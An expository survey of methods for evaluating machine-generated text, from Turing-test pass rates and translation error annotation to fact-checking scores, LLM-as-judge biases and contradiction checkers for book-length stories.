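A persona can raise the pass rate by making a model seem less capable. Not knowing something was one of the signs that most often helped participants correctly identify the real person. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed 23% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o without a persona (21%), partly because participants thought an AI would not be so rude. Ranking systems by pass rate would put ELIZA about level with a model that writes far better.

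Jones and Bergen's claim is narrower and well supported. They call the Turing test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They chose the persona in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, then preregistered their hypotheses and tested it on new participants, which guards against a lucky choice of prompt. The 73% is not evidence that GPT-4.5 writes better than people.

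### Judges, excerpts and human texts that flatter a system

A system can also get a high pass rate because the readers are not trying. Suppose careful readers would call 20% of its texts human. If half the readers guess at random, the pass rate rises to 35%. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an evaluation of machine-written story passages in which researchers hid one check question among 11, and crowd workers answered it little better than chance. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), some researchers had to recruit English teachers before their judges could tell machine text from human text.

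Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check participants' effort. Participants identified the human in 77% of the tests against ELIZA, so they were making some effort. The results still depended on who took part. Llama with the persona passed 45% of the time with undergraduates and 65% of the time with online workers. Jones and Bergen reported each group separately, which prevents readers from treating one group's result as a fixed property of the model.

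Short excerpts similarly help a weak system by giving readers less evidence. A pass rate from opening paragraphs therefore shouldn't be used to describe whole stories, and tests should use texts of the length that the claim covers.

A system can look as good as people simply because the human texts it is compared with are poor. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from a widely used collection of news articles on a scale of 1 to 7. The first three sentences of each article scored 6.23 on average, while the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after an adjustment for length.

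Stiennon and colleagues then examined 20 cases in which people had strongly preferred the article's opening sentences to the reference summary. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were probably "highlights" from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. If a system reproduced these human-written references exactly, people would still rate it lower than a program that copies the first three sentences. Researchers can catch this problem by having people rate the human texts too, and by comparing systems with a trivial method such as copying the opening sentences.

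## Evaluating passages of a paragraph to several pages

Rating the human texts too guards against a weak comparison, but the result also depends on how much of each text the raters see. Translation researchers learned this in 2018, after a Microsoft team reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, and the average scores for human and machine translations did not differ significantly.

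### Sentences and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same translations with professional translators. Each rater saw a human and a machine version side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Four raters judged adequacy (how well the English conveyed the Chinese), and four judged fluency from the English alone. They judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The table gives the share of judgements for each answer, calculated from the reported counts.

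| Question and unit | Human better | Machine better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

On adequacy, raters preferred the machine slightly more often for single sentences, but the difference could have been due to chance. For whole articles, they preferred the human versions by a statistically significant margin. On fluency, they preferred the human versions even for single sentences. For whole articles, they chose the machine less often, mainly because they declared more ties.

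Some translation faults show only when sentences are read together. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the name keeps changing.

The raters agreed weakly, with a kappa of 0.13 to 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The machine also translated each sentence without seeing the others. Current language models can translate with the other sentences in view, so the gap measured in 2018 may not be the same size for them.

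WMT now shows its annotators whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, called Error Span Annotation (ESA). An annotator reads the document in segments of about 100 words, marks the errors in each as minor or major, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Annotators spent between 23 and 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language pair. WMT (2026) planned to keep the document view for 2026 and show annotators several translations at once.

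Annotators who see a whole document can still miss incoherence if they score it in parts. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues built incoherent documents by taking each segment from a different translation system, so that names, terms and levels of politeness shifted from one paragraph to the next. Ten professional translators then used ESA to rate coherent and mixed documents translated from English to Korean. The coherent documents averaged 86.1 points and the mixed ones 86.9. Annotators also marked almost the same number of errors in each, 2.31 and 2.37 per segment. All 14 automatic metrics in the experiment also failed to distinguish the two kinds of document, including versions that took in the full document.

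The translators could have noticed the problem. When three raters saw matched passages and had to say which one read like the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent passage 87% of the time. But an ESA document score is the average of its segment scores, and the procedure doesn't require raters to judge how the segments fit together. The experiment covered only one language pair and one kind of incoherence, but it strongly suggests that rating essays or stories paragraph by paragraph can miss incoherence, so raters should also be asked directly about the whole text.

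### Marking errors

ESA is a simplified form of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators also classify each error. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out the version that translation researchers commonly use. The annotator highlights an error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and rates its severity. A program then adds up fixed penalties:

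- 25 points for a passage too garbled to analyse
- 5 points for any other major error
- 1 point for a minor error
- 0.1 points for minor punctuation errors

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment. The final score is the average over annotators, and 0 is best. Freitag and colleagues tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

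Suppose a translation reads "the minister resigned on friday before the vote" when the source says "after". An annotator would mark "before" as a major accuracy error, worth 5 penalty points. An awkward phrase later in the segment might add 1 point and a misplaced quotation mark 0.1, for a total of 6.1. BLEU penalized the same reversal less than it penalized a faithful paraphrase.

In the 2020 competition, the official English to German ranking put one of three human translations last among ten entries, but six professional translators using MQM ranked all three above every machine translation.

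The method is expensive, since Freitag and colleagues used three professional annotations per segment. Even skilled annotators miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. Agreement between annotators also varies widely, and at WMT in 2025 the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic).

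Error counts also miss what a translation does well. Kocmi and colleagues were surprised that literary texts got the highest scores in 2025, and suggested that annotators who look for errors may reward a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. One researcher reannotated 40 documents translated into Serbian and marked exceptionally idiomatic passages as well as errors. In that one person's judgement, the system with the most idiomatic writing had it in 5.7% of its words, but its official rank was only middling because it also made many grammatical errors.

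SCARECROW applies error marking to free text, which has no source to compare it with. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), crowd workers highlighted problems in paragraphs and gave each one a type, a severity rating and an explanation. The types include redundancy, self-contradiction and common-sense errors. If a story says that Mara has never owned a dog and two sentences later her old terrier runs to greet her, a worker would highlight the terrier, choose self-contradiction and explain the conflict.

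The project collected about 13,000 annotations of 1,300 paragraphs, with ten readers per paragraph and about three marked spans per annotation. Having many readers is useful because they notice different things and, without a source text, may disagree about what counts as an error. For example, one reader may mark a statement about the dog as an error while another thinks Mara is lying. The explanations help a researcher settle such cases, but reading 41,000 of them is a lot of work. Readers who see only one paragraph will also miss contradictions with earlier pages.

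### Blind comparison by experts

An editor may judge one essay better than another without being able to list the errors in either. In a blind comparison, researchers give an expert two texts written to the same brief, in random order and without the writers' names, and ask which is better and why. Several experts should judge each pair, since one may have unusual tastes.

Suppose three editors compare essays by two systems on 20 topics, and a majority prefers system A on 13 of them. That is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the systems could be equally good. Only more topics would narrow that range.

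Costs rise quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs. With 20 topics and three editors, that is 2,700 comparisons, or about 360 hours of reading if each essay has 1,000 words. Läubli and colleagues paid each translator about $189 to judge 55 short articles and 120 sentences. Agreement between judges is often modest, as their kappa values show. However, the creative writing graduates who compared literary excerpts agreed with one another far more than general readers did.

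A preference also doesn't show how strong it is or whether the preferred text is good, since readers may prefer one of two bad essays every time. If researchers compare only some pairs of systems to save money, a system that happened to be compared only with strong ones will look worse than it is.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tried to keep the advantages of comparison without these problems. Their annotators saw several translations of a document side by side, marked errors in each, and gave each an absolute score, guided by written descriptions of the score bands. Showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100.

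They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the saved time may reflect less thorough reading. Having a better translation on the screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, which is too little to matter if researchers shuffle the combinations. The experiment used 38 documents of at most four segments, and keeping three ten-page stories in mind at once would be much harder.

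### Checking single claims

For factual writing, a checker can ask how much of a text is true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known procedure in *FActScore*. A language model splits the text into short statements that each contain one fact. A person or a program looks up each statement in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and labels it supported or unsupported. The score is

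factual precision = supported claims / all claims.

Suppose a system writes a two-page profile of a chemist that contains 20 claims. If the source supports 17 of them, the score is 17/20, or 85%.

The 85% figure treats all claims as equal. The three errors could be her birth month, her school's name and a lecture title, or a false Nobel Prize, a false arrest and the wrong cause of death. The figure also stays at 85% if someone shuffles the sentences, if half of them are irrelevant to the reader's question, or if the profile never mentions that she fabricated her most famous data. If two paragraphs contradict each other, the false claim counts as one error, the same as a wrong date. Fiction usually has no source to check claims against.

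Precision also rewards saying little. The profile's author could delete everything except three safe claims and score 100%. The software released with FActScore therefore multiplies the score of a text with fewer than ten claims by e^(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of claims. This has the same form as BLEU's brevity penalty, and with three claims it reduces a perfect score to 10%. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues instead choose a number K of supported facts that a reader would want. They calculate recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and combine it with precision:

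F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table applies this to versions of the profile, with K set to 20.

| Version of the profile | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Same sentences, shuffled | 17 of 20 | 85% | 0.85 |
| Three safe claims | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.26 |
| Twenty trivial truths ("she was a person") | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1.00 |

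The recall term solves the problem of short texts, but it only counts a text's facts, so trivial ones still get full credit.

Checkers tend to agree when a claim is specific and the source is clear. For FActScore, human annotators gave the same label to about nine claims in ten, and the checking cost roughly $4 per biography. Wei and colleagues had a language model check claims with web searches, at less than a twentieth of the cost of crowd workers. The model agreed with the workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers sided with the model 76 times. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trained one model to extract and check all the claims together, which made the process more than six times faster.

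Even fast claim checkers can miss errors in how claims are combined. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes misleading stories built entirely from true statements, for example by changing the order of events so that a cause seems to follow its effect. Existing claim checkers, and language models that judged the whole text, ranked a faithful account above a misleading one less than 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The paper's own method, which also checks the order of events, did better by more than eight points.

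### Scoring against expected points

An examiner who marks an essay has a list of points that a good answer should make. Scoring against such a list catches omissions, which claim checking can't. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, automate the process. A language model splits a reference answer into points and gives each a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). It then decides whether the new answer covers each point fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). With w_i for the weights and m_i for the coverage, the score is

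alignment = Σ m_i × w_i / Σ w_i.

Suppose the question is why a council closed a bridge. The critical point, worth 3, is that inspectors found a cracked beam. The moderate point, worth 2, is that repairs would have cost more than a new bridge, and the minor point, worth 1, is that the closure began in March. An answer that explains that a beam was cracked, says only that repairs were expensive and omits the date scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. A separate penalty adds up the weights of the points that the answer contradicts and divides by the same total, so the penalty for giving the wrong month would be 1/6.

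Yu and colleagues tested the alignment score on ten tasks, including questions about stories, contracts and financial reports. Its rank correlation with GPT-4o's ranking of answer quality ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, while BLEU's ranged from −0.36 to 0.85. The researchers kept only answers that were far apart in GPT-4o's ranking. The correlations therefore mainly show that two automatic methods agree on easy cases, though the researchers describe the result as agreement with human annotations.

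The approach takes little effort once the points are written, and people can check the list before anyone uses it. Its weakness is that someone has to know in advance what a good answer contains. An original argument gets no credit if the reference answer lacks it, and a bare list of the expected points gets full marks although it would make a poor essay. For a story, a list of required events would test whether the writer followed instructions, which is a small part of what makes a story good.

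### Judging part of a text

Checking several pages takes a long time, so researchers look for ways to judge less of the text. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared annotators who gave a whole summary one score for faithfulness to its source with annotators who judged it clause by clause, using summaries of stories and biomedical papers. The clause-level scores varied less between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 for whole-summary scores. Judging only half of the clauses produced almost the same ranking of the summaries as judging all of them (Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 is an identical ranking).

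Sampling works here because a reader can check each clause separately, although it makes the score for a single text noisier. If a checker draws 10 claims at random from the chemist's profile, there is about a one in ten chance that all 10 are true, for a score of 100%, and the same chance that the score is 70%. These errors mostly cancel over hundreds of profiles.

Sampling is much worse at finding faults that involve two places in a text. If a 20-paragraph story contradicts itself once, a reader who sees 10 random paragraphs has only a 24% chance of seeing both halves of the contradiction. WMT faced a milder version of this problem in 2025, when its organisers cut documents for MQM to at most 12 source sentences to avoid tiring the annotators. This is sensible for counting mistranslations, but would not work for judging whether an argument reaches its conclusion. Researchers can sample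 for accuracy and grammar, but should have at least some people read the whole text for coherence.

### Crowd workers and expert readers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers with English teachers as judges of stories. The teachers' ratings distinguished stories written by people from stories written by a language model, but the workers' ratings did not, even when the workers had to meet strict entry requirements. The workers did better when they saw a machine story beside a human one, probably because the human story gave them a standard for comparison.

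Translation allows a cleaner comparison, because Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professionals use the same 0-to-6 scale. For Chinese to English, the crowd's average scores for ten entries all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and a machine translation ranked first. The professionals ranked both human translations first, at 4.34 and 4.29, ahead of the best machine translation at 4.03. When professionals used MQM instead, the difference between human and machine translations was larger. Adding more crowd workers would not have brought the crowd's ratings in line with the professionals', since crowd workers tend to accept subtle mistakes.

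Researchers now filter crowd ratings more carefully. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) began with a practice text whose quality was obvious and asked participants who misjudged it to reconsider. They then excluded anyone who finished the ten-minute survey in four minutes or less, or who gave a text the same rating on every question. Such filters remove careless raters, but those who remain may still lack the skill to judge the text.

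The same study suggests that lay readers also have trouble separating criteria. When they rated short German summaries for precision, completeness, coherence and logic, the ratings were so closely correlated that a statistical analysis grouped them as one quality. If readers of longer texts behave similarly, separate scores for "coherence" and "completeness" may both measure the same general impression.

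Ordinary readers are still the right judges of what they enjoy or understand, but claims about accuracy, structure or craft need experts.

### What references and authorship guesses still add

At this length, a reference text is most useful as a source of points the text should cover, or as another entry for the judges to rate. They may not rate it highest, since human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs at WMT in 2025. For 2026, WMT warned that any references it supplied would be machine translations edited by people or selected by software, so a high overlap with them would not show similarity to unaided human writing.

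Overlap scores are still useful in two narrower cases. WMT used one based on runs of characters for translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that its usual trained metrics worked in those languages. Overlap scores can also measure how well a text imitates a particular writer, since the goal there is resemblance. Jangra and colleagues tested whether metrics could tell which of two machine-written texts had been generated with samples of an author's work. BLEU was right 63% of the time and GPT-4.1 68%, a difference within the margin of error, and BLEU is much cheaper.

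Asking raters to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text is also useful when the text should sound human, as with a ghostwritten speech or a character's letters in a novel. To judge quality, it may be better to ask whether a passage reads like the work of one translator, a question that worked in the Korean translation experiment. This draws raters' attention to whether names, tone and terms are consistent across the whole passage, and both human and machine text can pass or fail.

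## Evaluating chapters and books

Someone has to read a whole book to judge whether it is coherent. That takes hours, so researchers who generate books often have people read only samples. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten language models write 325 books averaging 49,000 words. Ten volunteers rated one book per model, reading five randomly chosen passages from each. For *MultiGhostBench* (2026), pairs of volunteers did the same with generated books in several languages. Five passages can show whether the sentences are fluent, but they will hardly ever include both parts of a plot contradiction.

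The volunteers gave the passages average scores above 4 out of 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and diversity, but their agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Shetty and colleagues attributed this to differences in taste and to the length of the books, which makes a story hard to follow. They added that 70% of the ratings were within one point of each other. But careless raters would often be that close too on a five-point scale with averages between 3.3 and 4.4.

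Differences in taste can reverse the result of a test. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writing graduates and general readers disagreed about whether people or prompted models had written the better excerpts. Disagreement also raises costs, because researchers need more ratings to get a stable average. For this reason, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) decided in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* that they could not afford to have people compare their story generators directly. They checked a model judge against ten readers on short texts, then used the model for the rest. Yang and colleagues found that models judged the output in 46% of text generation papers in 2025 and people did so in 43%, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the models against people.

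### How a model judge works

Most model judges are ordinary chat models given a prompt that contains the text, a definition of each criterion, a scale, and usually a request for reasons before the score. The model might write a paragraph on a chapter's pacing and then give a score in a fixed format that a program can read, such as "plot: 3.5". Alternatively, the prompt can contain two texts and an instruction to choose the better one.

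How a model is prompted affects its verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine prompting strategies on five models. In the best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored two chatbot answers on five criteria, reasoned step by step and named the better one. It then judged them again in reverse order, and conflicting verdicts were recorded as a tie. The model's agreement with human verdicts rose by 7.5 percentage points, to 71%.

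Researchers check a judge by running it on texts that people have already judged. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 judges on three collections of short answers. On one collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. Correcting for chance explains part of the gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

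A model that judges one kind of text well may not judge another well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one set of short answers and twentieth on another, so success at judging chat is weak evidence that a model can judge novels.

### Biases towards position, length, style and praise

A judge comparing two texts may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2, choosing one position 69% of the time. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so it was reliable but not valid. Showing every pair in both orders largely cancels this bias but doubles the text the judge must process, which is expensive for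 novels.

Evidence conflicts on whether judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any judge. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without changing the content. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version more often, by 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one more often, by 4 and 12 points. The padded pairs are a better test of whether a judge rewards padding, because other differences between the answers in ordinary pairs can hide a preference for length. According to *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), several prompts that asked for more elaborate reasoning made this bias worse.

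The strongest bias in Soumik's tests was towards formatting. When the judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, they favoured markdown by 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On a sample of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This bias would rarely affect a comparison of novels, but it could easily decide a comparison of reports.

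For fiction, the most serious problem is that judges praise too much, especially when the text is machine-written. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. People and a model judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The table gives average ratings for four of the qualities.

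| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The human raters found the two sets about equally good. The judge gave every AI story the maximum score on six of the 11 qualities, so those scores could not show which AI stories were better. It also agreed poorly with readers on the human stories alone, with rank correlations of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

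Newer judges still tend to score too generously. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored answers 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than human experts did. GPT-5.4 was the exception. *LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a larger error in judging scientific literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On this chess-style scale, that gap means the judge would almost never prefer a human draft to one by GPT-5.2.

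Other evidence is more favourable. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of 200 stories had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings. One person's ratings correlated at 0.40 with the median of the other two. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which was not very well. The comparison slightly favours the model because the median of three ratings is steadier than the median of two.

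Averaging a model judge's scores over many stories cancels random errors, as it does with BLEU, but it does not remove a bias toward machine prose. Developers can therefore trust the judge more to compare two AI systems than to compare AI with human writers or to decide whether one manuscript is good.

### Published novels and their readers

Yang and Jin tested models as judges of whole novels. Their dataset, LongStoryEval, contains 600 new novels with their average Goodreads ratings and 340,000 reader reviews. The novels appeared in 2024 and January 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the judges could not have already learned about them. They used 150 of the novels for testing and compared three procedures for judging books too long to process in one pass.

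In chapter averaging, the judge scores each chapter after reading a plot summary of the earlier ones, and a program averages the scores. With a running verdict, the judge reads the book in order and revises its review and scores after each chapter. In the third procedure, a model condenses the book into a plot summary, a character analysis and a few excerpts that show the style, and the judge scores the book from these.

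The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ × 100) between each judge's overall scores and the readers' average ratings. The first row covers only books short enough for the model to read at once.

| Procedure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once | 5.5 | 4.8 | not tested |
| Chapter averaging | 15.2 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
| Running verdict | 10.9 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
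| Summary | 13.4 | 14.4 | 13.0 |

These correlations are very weak. Leaving ties aside, τ is the share of pairs that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With its best result, 15.2, GPT-4o agreed with readers about which of two novels was better 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When it read the whole book at once, it agreed 53% of the time. With 150 books, a judge that guessed would score anywhere between about −11 and 11, so the running verdict is hard to distinguish from guessing. The difference between chapter averaging and summaries is also too small to show which is better.

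Yang and Jin found that models focused on a book's strengths, so they gave good scores to novels that readers disliked. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5, but GPT-4o gave its plot 3.5. When the prompt asked for weaknesses as well as strengths, the models' evaluations became too critical. Scores from the commercial models also changed between runs at temperature 0, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs.

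Their own judge, NovelCritique, scored 27.7, meaning it put 64% of pairs in the right order, much better than GPT-4o. It is a small model trained on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 novels, and it judges from summaries. Some of the gain may come from learning which kinds of book get high ratings, since the model is also given each novel's genre and premise.

Current judges might do better, because the models in these tests date from 2024. The result also may not apply to generated novels. Publishers reject or edit out many of the worst faults in fiction before it is published, so the remaining differences are subtle and partly a matter of taste. Generated novels may have cruder faults that are easier to spot. But a judge's preference for machine prose, which can't affect a ranking of human novels, could distort a comparison between human and generated ones.

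An easier test is whether a judge ranks acclaimed books highly. *WebNovelBench* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to score the first ten chapters of 25 novels that had won China's Mao Dun Literature Prize, and they consistently ranked high among web novels. Prize winners differ greatly from typical web fiction, and a model may recognise them from its training data, so this result is weak evidence that the judge can tell two similar new novels apart.

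Judging a long text from a summary works only if the summary is sound. BooookScore, which Chang, Lo and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper on summarising books, measures one part of this, the summary's coherence. A language model checks each sentence of a book summary for a fixed set of coherence errors, such as mentioning a character without explaining who it is, and the score is the share of sentences with no error. The method does not compare the summary with the book, so a coherent summary that gets the plot wrong can still score well. Yang and Jin cite the same paper for the finding that people prefer summaries built up chapter by chapter, and they used that method. In their test, summaries from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as those from GPT-4o.

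### Generated stories of 20 and 100 pages

Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, used models to judge generated stories of 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). Their system, Magnet, uses one model to play each character, another to criticise the characters' proposed actions, and a third to turn the accepted actions into prose. They compared Magnet with two other multi-agent systems, StoryBox and StoryWriter, and with a single prompt to Claude Opus 4.7.

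GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as editors. Each wrote critical notes on the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences, and gave scores out of 100. The table shows averages over five stories for each method and length.

| Method | Notes, 20 pages | Notes, 100 pages | Score, 20 pages | Score, 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 208.0 | 200.7 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
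| StoryBox | 104.9 | 105.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120.3 | 106.4 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Magnet | 84.0 | 86.4 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Magnet did best on every measure, and Ho and colleagues report that its lead was statistically significant in each case. But the two measures did not always rank the systems the same way. At 20 pages, the single prompt received twice as many critical notes as StoryBox but a slightly higher score. At 100 pages, Magnet led StoryBox by less than one point out of 100, on five stories.

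The number of notes also hardly changes between 20 and 100 pages. But the editors examined the same number of sections and sentences at both lengths, so the longer stories may still have more faults overall. In a 100-page story, most contradictions between chapters will fall outside the five sections, and editors could catch them only when reading the whole story.

To check the judges, Ho and colleagues reread the relevant parts of the stories without knowing which system had written them or which judge had commented. They agreed with 268 of the judges' 320 notes (84%) and with the reasoning behind 80 of 96 scores (83%). This suggests most of the faults the judges reported were real, but the check can't measure how many they missed. No outside readers reported which stories they preferred.

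In the earlier evaluation in *StoryBox* (2025), 78 outside readers compared pairs of stories, and their preferences mostly matched those of the automatic judge. However, the readers preferred stories from IBSEN, which simulates actors and a director, to those from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 more strongly than the automatic judge did.

### Checking for contradictions

Evaluators can check for some faults without deciding whether a book is enjoyable. For example, a hospital file in a story might name a patient Michael Johnson when his identity card reads Robert Wilson. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a checker for such errors and applied it to stories that various models had written from 2,000 prompts. Each prompt called for 8,000 to 10,000 words.

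The checker is a language model, o4-mini, that works in steps. It first extracts passages that could conflict, searching separately for problems with plot and time, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and style. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and an explanation, so a person can check the finding without rereading the story. The score is

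error density = errors / (words / 10,000).

GPT-5 had an error density of 0.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.52. Dividing errors by length matters because some models wrote far less than the prompt requested. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's 9,050, so GPT-4o's density was 0.71. Density can still favor short stories, which establish fewer facts for later passages to contradict. *ConWriter* (2026) therefore recommends reading density together with length.

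Densities from different studies are not comparable. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* uses a modified version of the same test and reports a density of 5.4 for 10,000-word stories by the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly 50 times GPT-5's. The most likely explanation is that the judge or its instructions differed, since a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. The measure is useful for comparing systems within one study, but a single density is hard to interpret by itself.

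The same research found that the method fails on longer stories. When the judge read a whole story, the reported density of contradictions fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and by a similar amount between 50,000 and 100,000. The judge listed a smaller share of the contradictions as stories grew longer because there were too many to find in one reading, so the drop did not mean the writing had improved.

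To make stories of different lengths comparable, the judge reads each story in full but reports only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. Ignoring contradictions that surface earlier could be a serious omission, because Li, Guo and colleagues found that errors tended to appear around the middle of a story.

There is a little evidence on how well the checker agrees with readers. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares it with human assessments of 36 stories. Readers confirmed four of the eight types of error the checker reported, so half its reports were false, and they found one type that it missed. Its error densities were higher than the readers' for all three writing systems, but it agreed with them about which system made the most errors. With only five confirmed errors, the test is too small to give a dependable error rate, and none of this evidence comes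 from stories of 50,000 words or more.

### Checking repetition, length and outline

Repetition looks easy to measure because software can count repeated words. Shetty and colleagues used several measures of repetition on their generated books, including compression ratio, a text's file size divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means more repetition. The ratios for the ten models ranged from 2.58 to 2.96, compared with 2.65 for 100 human books, and they took this and similar results as a sign of comparable quality.

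The compression ratio can miss the repetition that readers would mind most. Shetty and colleagues used gzip, which finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,500 words, so it would usually miss a paragraph copied from ten chapters earlier. Like BLEU, it can't detect a scene repeated in different words. While building Magnet, Ho and colleagues noticed that characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps and that successive goals began to produce similar plots after about 40. They changed the system to force new goals. A count of repeated phrases would probably not have revealed the problem. Shetty and colleagues did not test whether readers found books with higher ratios more repetitive.

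A program can check length exactly, so the measure needs no validation against readers. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) uses prompts that ask for a fantasy novel with a set number of chapters and about the same number of words in each. The narrative-tracking research shows why such a check is needed. When asked for a 10,000-word story in one go, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target on only 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. The system in that research writes one chapter at a time, and a program rejects any chapter of the wrong length. However, a model can reach the target by padding.

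It is harder to check whether a book follows its outline, because someone has to decide whether each planned event happens. In Shetty and colleagues' study, volunteers gave the passages an average of 4.2 out of 5 for relevance, which included following the outline. A model could instead check the book against a list of planned events, much as it checks an essay against the points an examiner expects. This would reveal a missing duel or a murderer whose name changes, but not a duel that happens as planned and has no effect on the rest of the story.
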